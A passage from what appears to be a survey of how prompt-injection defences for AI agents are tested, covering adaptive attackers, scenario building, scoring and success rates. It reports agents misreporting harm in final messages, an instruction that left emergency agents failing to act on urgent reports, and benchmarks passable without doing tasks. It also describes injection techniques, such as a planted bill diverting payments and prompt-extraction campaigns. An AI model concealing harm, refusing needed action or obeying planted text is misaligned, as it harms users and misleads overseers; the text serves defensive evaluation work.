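The attackers who broke these defences had large budgets and detailed feedback, and for some attacks they also had the filter's own confidence score, so weaker attackers might have failed. *AutoDojo* adds that a test that involves people is hard for others to repeat. It introduces a much weaker automated attacker, which is told only how many times each planted text succeeded. The attacker doesn't know the user's request, so one text has to work on agents doing different tasks. In each of six rounds, a language model reads a ranked list of earlier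 attempts, suggests why they failed and writes one new text.

Even this attacker got past the filters fairly often. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the attack success rate rose from zero with the fixed attack to 28.0 percent against PIGuard, from 12.6 to 33.4 percent against DataFilter, and from 7.2 to 15.4 percent against Protect AI's detector.

Mechanisms that restrict the agent's actions or track its data held up better. The attack success rate stayed at about 8 percent for Progent and fell from 6.4 to 4.4 percent for ROPE, which blocks a sensitive argument in a tool call if its value came from outside text. On this model, CaMeL stopped every attack of both kinds but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.7 to 26.3 percent, the largest loss of any defence tested.

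One of the bank scenarios shows why filters struggle. A user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. In the fixed attack, the file contains a message addressed to the AI, and PIGuard removes most of it. In the adapted attack, the file looks like an ordinary bill with the attacker's account number on it. It contains nothing that reads as a command to the agent, so PIGuard lets it through and the agent pays the attacker.

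An adaptive attacker can evade a filter more easily when the user leaves more of the decision to outside text. The adaptive attack got past PIGuard in 17.3 percent of cases when the user's request specified everything, and in 54.2 percent when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. The second figure comes from only 24 cases, built on four user tasks. But people often leave out details when they delegate work to agents, so a test suite containing only fully specified requests will probably overstate how well a filter works.

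The choice of model also matters. The fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3 percent of cases against an undefended agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, so a defence would have almost nothing to prevent.

*METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed results on a larger set of realistic tasks. It converts three ordinary agent benchmarks, which cover personal assistants, customer service and command-line work, into injection tests with 183 attacks, each revised for at most twelve rounds. No defence combined strong security with strong performance on ordinary tasks. On the personal-assistant benchmark, attacks succeeded 50.0 percent of the time without a defence, 35.4 percent with MELON, and 22.9 percent with DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan made from the user's request.

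Spotlighting did surprisingly well there. It halved the rate to 25.0 percent, while the score on ordinary tasks fell only from 82.5 to 80.4. The 99 percent in the table above is much higher, but it comes from different tasks and from attackers who had far more attempts. This toolkit also doesn't require attacks to be tailored to the defence. Its rates are best read as lower bounds on what a determined attacker could achieve.

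The attack success rate against CaMeL was zero on the two benchmarks where it could run, but CaMeL completed no tasks at the command line. Wang and colleagues warn that technical limits on delivering the planted text affected CaMeL's results. Their main success rate counts attacks that never reached the agent as failed attacks.

He et al. tested seven existing defences on small open models against both fixed and adaptive attacks. On one model, the most successful fixed attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7 percent, compared with 41.8 percent for the most successful adaptive attack. Some of that difference may come from the choice of cases. The fixed attacks ran on 420 cases, but the adaptive ones ran on only 40, which the researchers had selected because the undefended agent was vulnerable in them.

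Averaged over all the attacks, the adaptive attacks did no better than the fixed ones when there was no defence, with success rates of 32.1 and 33.3 percent. The rate against Spotlighting hardly changed either. Adaptation seems to matter most for defences that do well against fixed attacks. The success rate rose from 3.3 to 33.8 percent against PIGuard, and from 3.9 to 20.8 percent against MELON.

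The same researchers propose a defence called RETA, which trains the model to check whether each tool call follows from the user's request. None of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it in more than four of 40 cases (10 percent), and the agent completed almost as many ordinary tasks as before. RETA looks promising, but its designers ran these tests themselves, so someone else needs to attack it. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen image defences even though most of their designers had also run adaptive tests.

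### When the adaptive attack does worse

According to the formula at the start of this section, an adaptive attacker who is also allowed to use the fixed attack should never do worse than a static attacker, except by chance. But in many of the *AutoDojo* results, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one. Against an undefended agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fixed attack succeeded in 50.4 percent of cases and the adaptive attack in 34.7 percent.

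The explanation is that the researchers start the search from existing attacks but require the final one to be new, because they want to measure what adaptation adds. A real attacker would use the old attack if it worked better. A tester should therefore run both the old and new attacks and judge each scenario by whichever works better, as Athalye and colleagues recommend.

Some attacks fail because the attacker is weak. Wang and colleagues tried several language models to write the attacks. Three reached success rates of at least 50 percent, but a GPT model reached only 29 percent because its safety training made it refuse to write injections. A developer who tested her filter with that model could easily mistake the model's refusals for the filter's robustness.

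More information doesn't always help an automated attacker. *AutoDojo* gave its attacker the PIGuard filter's internal scores and the reason for each failure, and the attacker's success rate fell from 28.0 to 23.4 percent. The attacker had concentrated on getting text past the filter, and that text was worse at steering the agent.

An automated attacker may also keep repeating one trick. He and colleagues trained a model on attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker that had settled on a couple of templates. The model became better at resisting those, but the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent. A thousand generated attacks may thus include only a few distinct kinds.

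A low success rate for adaptive attacks should come with evidence that the attacker was competent. The simplest check is to run the same attacker, with the same budget, against the agent with the mechanism switched off, and against an older defence that others have already broken. If the attacker fails there too, the low rate is little evidence that the new mechanism works.

### A long campaign against nine configurations

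Attackers may also stop too early. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, published in April 2026 by the company Swept AI with the University of Michigan, tested nine configurations of a chatbot whose standing instructions contained three secrets. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round, kept the five that revealed the most, and rewrote them for the next round. A scoring program gave 0.30 for each secret that appeared in a reply and smaller amounts for other parts of the instructions.

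After 25 rounds, only the undefended chatbot had revealed everything. The researchers then continued testing each configuration until it scored at least 0.9, the score for revealing all three secrets, or until 500 rounds had passed. A screen on incoming messages failed in round 39 and a set of security rules in round 49. Marking the user's text as data lasted until round 84, ranking the instructions by priority until round 247, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt until round 277.

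The failures were sudden, with scores staying near zero for most of a campaign and then jumping to 0.9 or more in a single round. A tester who had stopped at round 200 would have had almost no warning of the last two failures.

Every configuration leaked except those with an output filter, which is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the standing instructions. Nothing leaked in six further runs of 500 rounds each. The researchers conclude that developers should enforce security boundaries in application code and not rely on the model under attack. That fits the results for CaMeL and Progent, but there are three reasons to be cautious about how much the experiment adds.

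First, the filter and the scoring program look for nearly the same thing, since both search for exact pieces of text. If the model had revealed a secret in a disguised form, both could have missed it. The result of zero leaks therefore shows only that no secret got out in its original form.

The model-based defences did better together than the paper's summary suggests. With every layer except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the highest score was 0.10. Leaking a single secret scores 0.30, so none of these leaks contained one. This combination is an exception, at least within 500 rounds, to the finding that every defence relying on the model eventually leaked its secrets.

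Third, the chatbot had no tools. A program can reliably check a reply for three known secrets, but nobody can list in advance every harmful email that a mail assistant might send. Swept AI also sells tools for verifying such safeguards and recommends them in the paper.

### How much does it cost to break a mechanism?

Critics of adaptive testing can reasonably object that no attacker has unlimited resources. A spammer won't make thousands of attempts on one mailbox, and a provider may close his account after the first few dozen. If a filter stops everyone except a well-funded expert, most users would be glad to have it. Nasr and colleagues say they set out to test whether each defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break.

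Their own figures weaken the objection, because the successful attacks took few queries. The median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. An attacker can also develop a message on his own copy of the mail assistant and then send it to a thousand strangers, which makes the effort per victim very small.

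Still, it would be better to measure how many attempts an attacker needs than to argue about it. Let $F(b)$ be the share of scenarios that an attacker breaks within $b$ attempts. A static test with one try per scenario gives a single point on this curve, and a report of "broken" or "not broken" gives another. With the whole curve, a reader can choose the number of attempts that fits the threat. The bank's developer might care about $F(1000)$, and the developer of a recipe assistant about $F(5)$.

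Attack success can grow very differently as the attacker gets more attempts. On GPT-4o-mini, the *AutoDojo* attacker got past PIGuard in 26.0 percent of cases after two rounds, 28.0 after six and 30.8 after twelve, so most of its success came in the first two rounds. The chatbot in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* held out for a long time and then failed completely. Doubling the number of attempts in a short test would have changed little for PIGuard, but might have reversed the verdict on the chatbot.

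A summary of how many queries an attack needs should include the scenarios that survived, because leaving them out can understate a defence's effect. Nasr and colleagues calculate the median only over the scenarios that search broke. For GPT-5 Mini, this median was 58 queries without a defence and 73.5 with Spotlighting. But search broke 75 percent of the scenarios without a defence and only 47 percent with Spotlighting. Over all scenarios, the median is therefore below 800 queries without a defence and above 800 with Spotlighting, where more than half of the scenarios were still unbroken when the 800-query budget ran out.

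The contest with human attackers also shows that a broken defence can still make attacks harder. In one challenge on Gemini 2.5 Pro, people succeeded with 11.1 percent of their submissions when there was no defence and with 0.4 percent when MELON was on. Counting by scenario hides this difference, because people got through in both cases.

Even these rates are only a rough guide to how much effort an attack takes. The contest rewarded short attacks, so people who had already succeeded kept submitting shorter versions. In another challenge, 23.8 percent of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter and 9.3 percent without it. This is probably because the submissions came from different people at different stages of their work, as the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers.

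Attack budgets are easier to compare in money than in queries, because a query to a large model costs more than one to a small model. Wang and colleagues spent between $0.32 and $0.39 to generate each attack, including finding a place to plant it. Running all the defences cost more than writing the attacks. At these prices, a diverted payment of a few dollars would cover several attacks, and a developer whose product has paying customers can afford adaptive testing.

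### What fixed sets still do well

Fixed attack sets are still useful because a failure on one is solid evidence of a weakness, though it is easy to read too much into a pass. If an attack that has been public for two years still works on the mail assistant, the developer can postpone the expensive test until she has fixed the weakness.

Many real attackers are unsophisticated. They copy an attack that worked elsewhere and send it to everyone. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against these attackers, and a fixed set of known attacks is a sensible way to measure that value.

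Fixed sets are also better for regression checks, in which a developer repeats the same tests after every change to make sure old problems haven't returned. Suppose she updates the assistant's model and the adaptive attack success rate rises from 12 to 16 percent. The new model may be weaker, or the attacker may have written better attacks this time, since it writes different ones on every run. With a fixed set, she can see exactly which attacks used to fail and now succeed, although she should still repeat each one several times.

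A developer can combine the two kinds of test by running an adaptive attack before a release and adding every attack that succeeds to the fixed set for later versions. She should keep some of these attacks as held-out scenarios. *AutoDojo* released a library of its optimized attacks, which gives other developers a harder fixed set to start from. A filter trained on that library should catch more of those attacks, but an attacker can rerun the same loop against the retrained filter.

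## How a scenario is built and checked

Static and adaptive attacks both need a scenario to run in, and a badly built scenario can make a mechanism look better or worse than it is. For example, if the mail assistant never opens the message that carries the attack, the filter will seem to have stopped it.

### One scenario for the mail assistant

The developer starts by choosing the harm. "The assistant leaks private mail" is too vague to test, so she narrows it to "the assistant sends the price from a confidential contract to someone outside the company." In *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the definition of every tested harm must include the violation, the service or resource where it happens, and the conditions that show it has happened.

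The harmful action should also resemble the agent's normal work, since a grossly out-of-place action is easy to catch. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) includes a scenario in which an assistant checks a user's mail for urgent messages. A fake marketing email is designed to make the assistant mark a contract-deadline warning as read and omit it from its summary. Mail assistants routinely mark messages as read, so a check for unusual tool calls would probably miss this.

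Next she defines the threat model. The attacker might be a stranger who can email the user and knows which assistant the user has, but can't see the user's mailbox or requests. Writing this down stops the developer from accidentally giving the attacker extra knowledge. Such knowledge doesn't always help much. When Debenedetti and colleagues put the correct names of the user and the model into an attack, its success rate rose only from 45.8 to 47.7 percent, although a wrong guess at the user's name cut it to 23.2 percent.

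The environment is a set of data that the tools can read and change. AgentDojo fills its simulated office with invented data that people wrote or inspected. The developer needs a few hundred messages, including a dozen about the project and one with the contract attached. Her tools have to act on this data, so that a sent message appears in the sent folder. Having a language model imitate the tools is quicker, but Debenedetti and colleagues warn that an injection might fool that model too.

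The agent's ordinary task is to send the manager a weekly summary. The tester lists the tool calls that a correct run needs: a search, a dozen reads and one send. AgentDojo stores such a list for every task and uses it to place attacks where the agent will read them.

Testers have to put the attack where a real attacker could. An outside supplier, for example, can write the body of a message about the project, but not the user's own notes. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) marks the spot with a placeholder, so that testers can swap attacks without rebuilding the scenario. In a review of a doctor, the placeholder goes in the review text, and the reviewer's name and star rating stay the same. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks worked best near the end of a tool's result, so a test suite that always puts them at the beginning may understate the risk.

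The developer also makes a matched control, with neutral text in place of the attack. Her success rule searches the sent folder for a message sent outside the company that contains the contract price. She should invent a price that appears nowhere else in the mailbox, so that its presence in an outgoing message indicates a leak.

Feng and colleagues write the core of such a test as

$$\sigma = \langle g,\ s_0,\ V_g \rangle, \qquad y = V_g(\tau, s_T) \in \{0, 1\}.$$

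Here $g$ is the harm, $s_0$ is the starting state of the environment, and $V_g$ is a program that reads the record of the run, $\tau$, and the final state, $s_T$, and returns 1 if the harm occurred. In the VERA system, a language model sets up $s_0$ by calling the mail server and other services. VERA saves those calls as a script and replays them, so every run starts from the same state.

### From one scenario to a thousand

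Writing every scenario by hand is slow, so test builders combine parts. Zhan and colleagues went through 330 tools and found 17 that return text an outsider could edit. They wrote one user request for each of these tools, plus 62 attacker instructions, 30 that harm the user directly and 32 that steal data. Pairing every request with every instruction gives $17 \times 62 = 1{,}054$ cases.

The 629 cases in AgentDojo's first version pair 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairings at more than 900.

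These totals don't measure variety. Adding one user request to InjecAgent creates 62 more cases, but only the request is new. Cases that share an attacker goal also tend to succeed or fail together. One goal in AgentDojo's travel environment requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. Attacks with this goal failed against GPT-4o on all 20 travel tasks, which is closer to one observation than to 20 independent ones.

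Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If $m$ cases on average share a goal, and their outcomes have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ cases carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. AgentDojo has about 23 cases per goal. With an invented correlation of 0.3, its 629 cases would be worth about 80.

Pairing is still useful because some attacks depend on what the user asked for. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple defence in which the agent picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside text. This reduced the attack success rate to 7.5 percent, largely because many user tasks only required reading, while the attacker needed to send or change something. The tools for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack in only 17 percent of cases. The weekly summary is one of these cases, since the assistant needs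 the send tool to complete it. The same defence might have looked nearly useless in a suite made up mostly of such requests.

Even a large suite may also miss weaknesses if its attacks vary little in wording. InjecAgent's basic version inserts each attacker instruction unchanged. When Zhan and colleagues put the same phrase in front of every instruction, the attack success rate against a GPT-4 agent rose from 24 to 47 percent.

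VERA combines 124 kinds of harm, 77 attack methods and 30 kinds of environment, which Feng and colleagues drew from about 800 papers. There are 286,440 possible combinations. The system sampled ten environments for each pair of harm and method, then removed combinations that made no sense or repeated others, leaving 39,078 candidates. Further filtering reduced these to 1,600 scenarios. The scenarios cover a much broader range than the two older suites, but all 30 kinds of environment run on five underlying services: email, code hosting, payments, messaging and web search.

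Readers can better judge how varied the scenarios are if the test builders report the number of distinct tasks, attacker goals and attack wordings along with the total, and break down the results by goal.

### Scenarios assembled from real text

Invented messages tend to be tidier than real ones. For *SentryBench*, Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed (2026) built scenarios for emergency-service agents from real emergency-call transcripts, messages sent during disasters, and attack texts from public collections. They added their own instructions to connect the attacks to the agent's tools, which can dispatch responders, send public alerts and look up citizens' records.

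| Kind of scenario | Number | Failure under test |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent report, no attack | 40 | Agent doesn't act |
| Ambiguous report, no attack | 38 | Agent overreacts |
| Attack meant to suppress a response | 38 | Agent doesn't act |
| Attack meant to cause a false alert | 30 | Agent overreacts |
| Attack meant to obtain too many records | 24 | Agent violates privacy |
| Attack hidden in a tool's result | 20 | Agent overreacts |

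The test set includes 78 scenarios without an attack because an agent that never acts would resist most attacks perfectly. When Yusuf and colleagues instructed agents to refer a case to a person instead of acting when in doubt, attack success fell by at most 3.7 percentage points. With this instruction, two of the three models failed to act on 100 percent of urgent reports, up from 44.4 and 62.5 percent without it. The 100 percent figures are imprecise because those two models were tested on only 45 of the 190 scenarios, which included about nine urgent reports. The third model was tested on all 190, and its failure rate on urgent reports rose from 37.5 to 65.0 percent.

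Real text can still be labeled incorrectly. The third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed to act on 18 percent of the urgent call transcripts but on 83 percent of the short disaster messages. The researchers conclude that the agent responds more to the form of a message than to the danger. But some of the short messages may not have called for a dispatch, since the researchers chose them partly because they related to a disaster, and checking this would require reading them.

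Yusuf and colleagues also tested their own defence, which refers a risky tool call to a person if a detector finds signs of an attack. They worded some attacks so that the detector would catch them and others so that it wouldn't. The defence's score therefore depends partly on the proportion of each.

### Scenarios written by models

Language models can write scenarios much faster than people, but the quality of the scenarios depends on how carefully people check them. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a suite of 580 scenarios from Vectara, a company that sells an agent platform. For each scenario, a model invents a user's goal, writes the request, simulates the tools' responses, lists the correct tool calls and sets criteria for a good answer. Automatic checks send faulty parts back for rewriting. Three production models then attempt the scenario, and at least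 two people independently review the results. The scenario is kept only if the reviewers approve it.

The system makes an adversarial version of a scenario by changing a tool's response. In one pair, a customer asks for all her orders from the past 30 days. The tool returns five orders in the ordinary version. In the altered version it returns three, with some details missing and a note that there are five in total, and the agent has to report the gap without inventing the rest. Only 182 of the 580 scenarios have such a change, and the changes include errors, oversized results and ambiguous matches as well as injections, so the total overstates how thoroughly the suite tests for attacks.

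Naik and colleagues removed scenarios that had several equally good solutions, because these produced inconsistent scores. This is reasonable, but it probably excludes requests like "sort out my inbox", which leave many decisions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the scenarios, checked them and judged the agents' answers, so the human reviewers were the main protection against errors the model tended to miss.

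*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) relied less on people. Experts wrote seven scenarios for each of 16 kinds of failure. A model used them as examples to write 100 more of each kind, and automatic filtering kept 60 of those, for a total of $16 \times (7 + 60) = 1{,}072$ scenarios. Two people then reviewed 160 of the 960 generated scenarios and gave passing ratings in 95.9 percent of their judgements. A pass meant at least three out of five for the risk label, the realism and the design of the tools. The sample wasn't random, because it followed the order in which the filter had kept the scenarios, and the ratings weren't used to choose which scenarios stayed in the suite. If the other 800 are about as good, roughly 40 of the 960 would fail.

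Each kind of scenario in this suite has a safe path as well as a risky one. In one example, an agent has to update a building permit. According to a summary, every inspection passed, but in the original records the fire inspection is still pending. The agent can be useful without causing harm by leaving the permit open and asking a supervisor.

The length of a scenario also affects the result. Jia and colleagues normally stopped each run after four turns. When they allowed ten turns on 180 of the scenarios, the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3 to 49.4 percent. For failures that build up over long tasks, the share rose from 62.9 to 80.0 percent.

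Feng and colleagues describe only automatic filtering for VERA's 1,600 scenarios. VERA is the largest of these three suites and has the least evidence that people have read its scenarios.

### Attacks from public competitions

In a public competition, the organisers build the scenarios and the participants supply the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues ran one with 41 scenarios, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. Participants could change only one marked piece of outside text. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent cause harm and hide it from the user in its final answer. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

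The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, participants succeeded at least once against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all 37. The researchers call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single-turn attack, because participants saw the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which tool call to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much. But the attempts also include early drafts and the work of beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same knowledge could well succeed against Opus more than 0.5 percent of the time.

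Competitions bring in ideas that the organisers wouldn't have had, though fewer than the number of attacks suggests. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Effort was also uneven, because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack. The organisers hid the models' names to reduce this problem, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

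Developers who reuse competition attacks as a fixed set should check which model each attack originally beat, because a set collected from weak models would make a strong model look safer than it is. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time against each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, none worked on Opus.

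The organiser, Gray Swan, has since run much larger contests. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people took part in one in November 2026 and sent 5.7 million messages, of which 2.8 percent broke a model. Only 1,179 participants succeeded at least once. The success rate per message ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for the weakest model. The challenges were different from those in the earlier contest, so these figures can't show whether agents have improved.

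### Checking the scenario itself

Before the developer trusts her contract scenario, she needs to know that the assistant can finish the task, that the harm can happen, and that the control is harmless.

An impossible task can make an agent give up before it reaches the attack, and the tester may count this as resistance. Naik and colleagues rejected a scenario in which a customer asked for the refund status of all her returned orders. The agent's tools could look up the refund for a known order but couldn't list which orders had been returned. In its solution, the model that wrote the scenario had used order numbers that no agent could have known, which hid the problem.

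Human review doesn't catch every such fault. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used language models to audit a benchmark of scientific tasks that people had already reviewed. The audit found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed, including some that made tasks unsolvable. Auditing 50 complex tasks with five models cost under $15, although experts still had to review the findings. The method hasn't yet covered interactive tool use, so it might miss faults in a mail scenario.

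When an agent fails, the tester also has to decide whether the agent or the scenario is at fault. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) compares the request given to the agent with what the test requires. Suppose a user asks the agent to write a summary and send it to her manager. The agent is at fault if it doesn't send it, but the scenario is at fault if the test rejects the summary for lacking a subject line that nobody asked for.

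Checking that the harm can happen is just as important. Zhan and colleagues found that about 30 percent of their model-written attacker instructions left out details the tool needed. For example, an instruction to sell Bitcoin didn't specify the currency to sell it for. An agent willing to obey would have had to ask for the currency, and the test would have recorded a failed attack. The researchers added the missing details by hand.

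In AgentDojo's more general check, testers give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request. If the mail assistant can't send the contract price to an outside address even when its user asks it to, a failed injection is no evidence of safety. The developer can also test her success rule without a model. She runs the harmful tool calls from a script and confirms that the rule reports harm, then runs the correct calls for the weekly summary and confirms that it doesn't. Such rules are often weak. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) audited agent benchmarks and, in all but one, found ways to pass at least 90 percent of the tasks without doing them.

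The control should let a capable agent finish the task without triggering the harm rule. In VERA's benign versions, agents succeeded an average of only 70.5 percent of the time, from 58.0 percent for OpenClaw to 80.1 percent for Claude Code. Feng and colleagues note that a failed benign run may mean that the starting state or the checking program is wrong. Agent mistakes and technical breakdowns also cause failures, and the average doesn't show how much each cause contributes. Comparing agents on each scenario would help, because if four capable agents all fail the same control, the scenario is probably faulty.

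VERA's benign versions measure only whether the agent completes the task, not whether the harm occurs. In the attack versions, the harm occurred in 90.6 percent of runs when the attacker controlled the user's messages, and in 93.9 percent when the attacker could also alter tool results. Without the harm rate in the benign runs, nobody can work out how much of this harm the attacks caused. The developer can avoid this problem by applying both the task rule and the harm rule to every version of her scenario.

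### Why some suites stay private

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they don't end up in models' training data. A model that has trained on the contract scenario may recognize it and behave well in that test without being any safer with a new message. Developers can also tune a filter to a public test suite, deliberately or not.

Dziemian and colleagues published their test environments but withheld most of the attack texts, partly because many of the attacks still worked. The 95 attacks they published had worked against Qwen and failed against every closed model. Each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart received all the attacks. Other researchers can ask for a test on the full set.

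Errors in a private scenario are harder to find because outsiders can't tell whether it is solvable or whether its control is harmless, and they have to trust the owner's checks. Scenarios also don't stay private indefinitely, because testing a model on a company's servers means sending the scenarios to that company. The owner of a private suite can at least publish its construction method, a few sample scenarios and the results of its controls, and let an independent auditor read the rest.

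## Deciding whether the mechanism failed

Suppose the mail assistant finishes the contract scenario with the filter on and reports that it has sent the weekly summary to the manager. The developer still has to find out whether the contract price also went to an outsider. She can accept the assistant's own account, ask another model to judge the record of the run, or run a state check on the sent folder. On one benchmark, a model judge and a state check gave harm rates 40 percentage points apart for the same agent.

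### The agent's own account

The agent's account takes no extra work to obtain, but it is the least reliable of the three. Wang and colleagues, who rebuild reported incidents as tests, compared agents' final messages with the harm that code detected in the environment. Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 136 sessions, and its final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of them (57 percent). GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49 harmful sessions (37 percent).

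These omissions may be failures to notice the harm rather than lies. In 164 harmful sessions from two models, the agent never named the hazard in its text before the harmful step.

Attackers may also want the agent to hide the harm from the user. In Gray Swan's competition with 464 participants, described in *Your AI agent can be compromised*, an attack counted as successful only if the harm was hidden. The competition's success rates therefore measure only concealed harm, and the rate of all harm may be higher.

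The developer should still investigate if the assistant reports that it forwarded the contract, but she learns very little if it reports nothing unusual.

### Model judges and state checks

Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAgentSafety*, ran agents on 356 workplace tasks and scored each run in two ways. A script inspected the final files, databases and websites for a specific harm. GPT-4.1 read the agent's reasoning and actions and chose one of four labels: safe, unsafe and completed, unsafe but not completed, or failed before reaching the hazard. These are the results for four of the seven models, leaving out runs that never reached the hazard:

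| Model running the agent | Unsafe according to the judge | Unsafe according to the state check | Judge says safe, state check finds harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 15.0% |

The judge rated o3-mini the least safe of the seven models, while the state check put it level with the safest. Much of the difference comes from harmful actions that the agent attempted but didn't complete, which only the judge counts. o3-mini completed few tasks correctly and may have failed at many harmful ones too. A developer who wants to know whether her filter prevented a leak needs the state check. If she plans to switch to a more capable model, she should also look at the failed attempts.

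The two methods flagged the same number of Claude Sonnet 4 runs, but they didn't flag the same ones. On 15 percent of tasks, the state check found harm in a run that the judge did not flag. The judge must therefore have flagged about as many runs in which the state check found no harm, so the methods disagreed on roughly 30 percent of tasks.

To check the judge, two experts labelled a random sample of 100 GPT-4o runs. They called 71.7 percent unsafe, twice the judge's 35.9 percent. The judge often missed cases where the agent called tools to carry out a harmful request without agreeing to it in words. It also mistook harmless error messages for signs that the agent had failed before reaching the hazard. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that the unsafe rates they report are probably too low.

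Other researchers have had better results with judges. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, a judge and human experts disagreed on at most two of 40 cases for each model. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) also reports Cohen's kappa for a different experiment, with 25 cases for each of two models. This statistic corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judge and the person agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. If 90 percent of runs are harmful, a judge that always answers "harmful" agrees with the person 90 percent of the time, but its kappa is zero. The judge in the experiment scored 0.72 and 0.82, which is good agreement on a small sample.

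In *SafePro* (2026), judges from three companies gave consistent comparisons of the agents, and none rated its own model safer. The main judge received written criteria for unsafe behaviour on each task, which probably helped. But judges can agree and still all miss the same kind of harm, so a developer should also compare her judge with human labels on her own scenarios.

State checks also miss some failures. The contract check searches the sent folder for the price, so it misses a leak through a calendar invitation or a price written out in words. It can't recognize an abusive message either. *AgentAuditor* (2025) describes rules as efficient and easy to interpret, and model judges as better at detecting implicit harm.

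A state check can also overcount harm. In two of the replications by Wang and colleagues, a malicious mail server copies every message, so the check records harm whenever the agent sends any mail. The result then depends more on the server than on the agent's judgement.

A simple state check also returns "no harm" both when the assistant resists an attack and when it crashes at login. In *OpenAgentSafety*, the judge classified 35 to 49 percent of tasks as failing before the agent reached the hazard. That range is probably too high, but it still shows how easily an incompetent agent can look safe. The developer can add a line of code that records whether the assistant opened the planted message, and report the runs in which it didn't separately.

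A tester can also choose the scoring method separately for each scenario. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), code scores 50 pop-up attacks by checking whether the agent clicked inside the pop-up, and a model judges the other 250 tasks. For two of the agents, the researchers compared the model's verdicts on all 250 tasks with expert labels.

### Success per attempt, per scenario and within k attempts

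Once the developer has scored the runs, she has to combine them into a rate. Suppose she tests $m$ scenarios with $n$ attempts at each, and $c_i$ of the attempts at scenario $i$ succeed. The attack success rate within $k$ attempts is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1 - \binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction in the brackets is the chance that $k$ attempts, drawn at random from the $n$, all fail. With $k=1$ the formula gives the share of attempts that succeed, and with $k=n$ it gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. The formula treats the attempts as interchangeable. If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, the developer should instead count the scenarios in which at least one of the first $k$ attempts succeeded.

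People often try to work out the rate within $k$ attempts from the rate for a single one. If an attack succeeds 0.2 percent of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 is

$$1 - 0.998^{15} \approx 3.0\%.$$

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an attack success rate of 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts on a prompt-injection benchmark built with Gray Swan. If the attempts were independent, a 0.2 percent rate would give about 3.0 percent within 15. Rounding can explain only part of the gap, because the single-attempt rate could be as low as 0.15 percent, which would still give 2.2 percent.

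The rest probably comes from differences between scenarios. If every attack succeeded in two of 1,000 scenarios and none succeeded in the others, the success rate would be 0.2 percent for one attempt and still 0.2 percent for 15, because further attempts would only break the same two scenarios again. If all 1,000 were equally vulnerable, with a 0.2 percent chance of success per attempt, the rate within 15 attempts would be 3.0 percent. Anthropic's figure lies between these two rates.

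The gap is larger for more vulnerable models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 3.1 percent to 20.0 percent on the same benchmark, where independent attempts would give 38 percent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older Claude model: 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100. Independent attempts would give 38 percent for ten and 99 percent for 100. The error from assuming independence grows with the number of attempts, so a developer who needs the rate for 100 attempts has to run a test with at least 100.

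Anthropic also tested Opus 5 with an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each scenario. With the model's extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards, the results were:

| Setting | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Expected if all scenarios were equally vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
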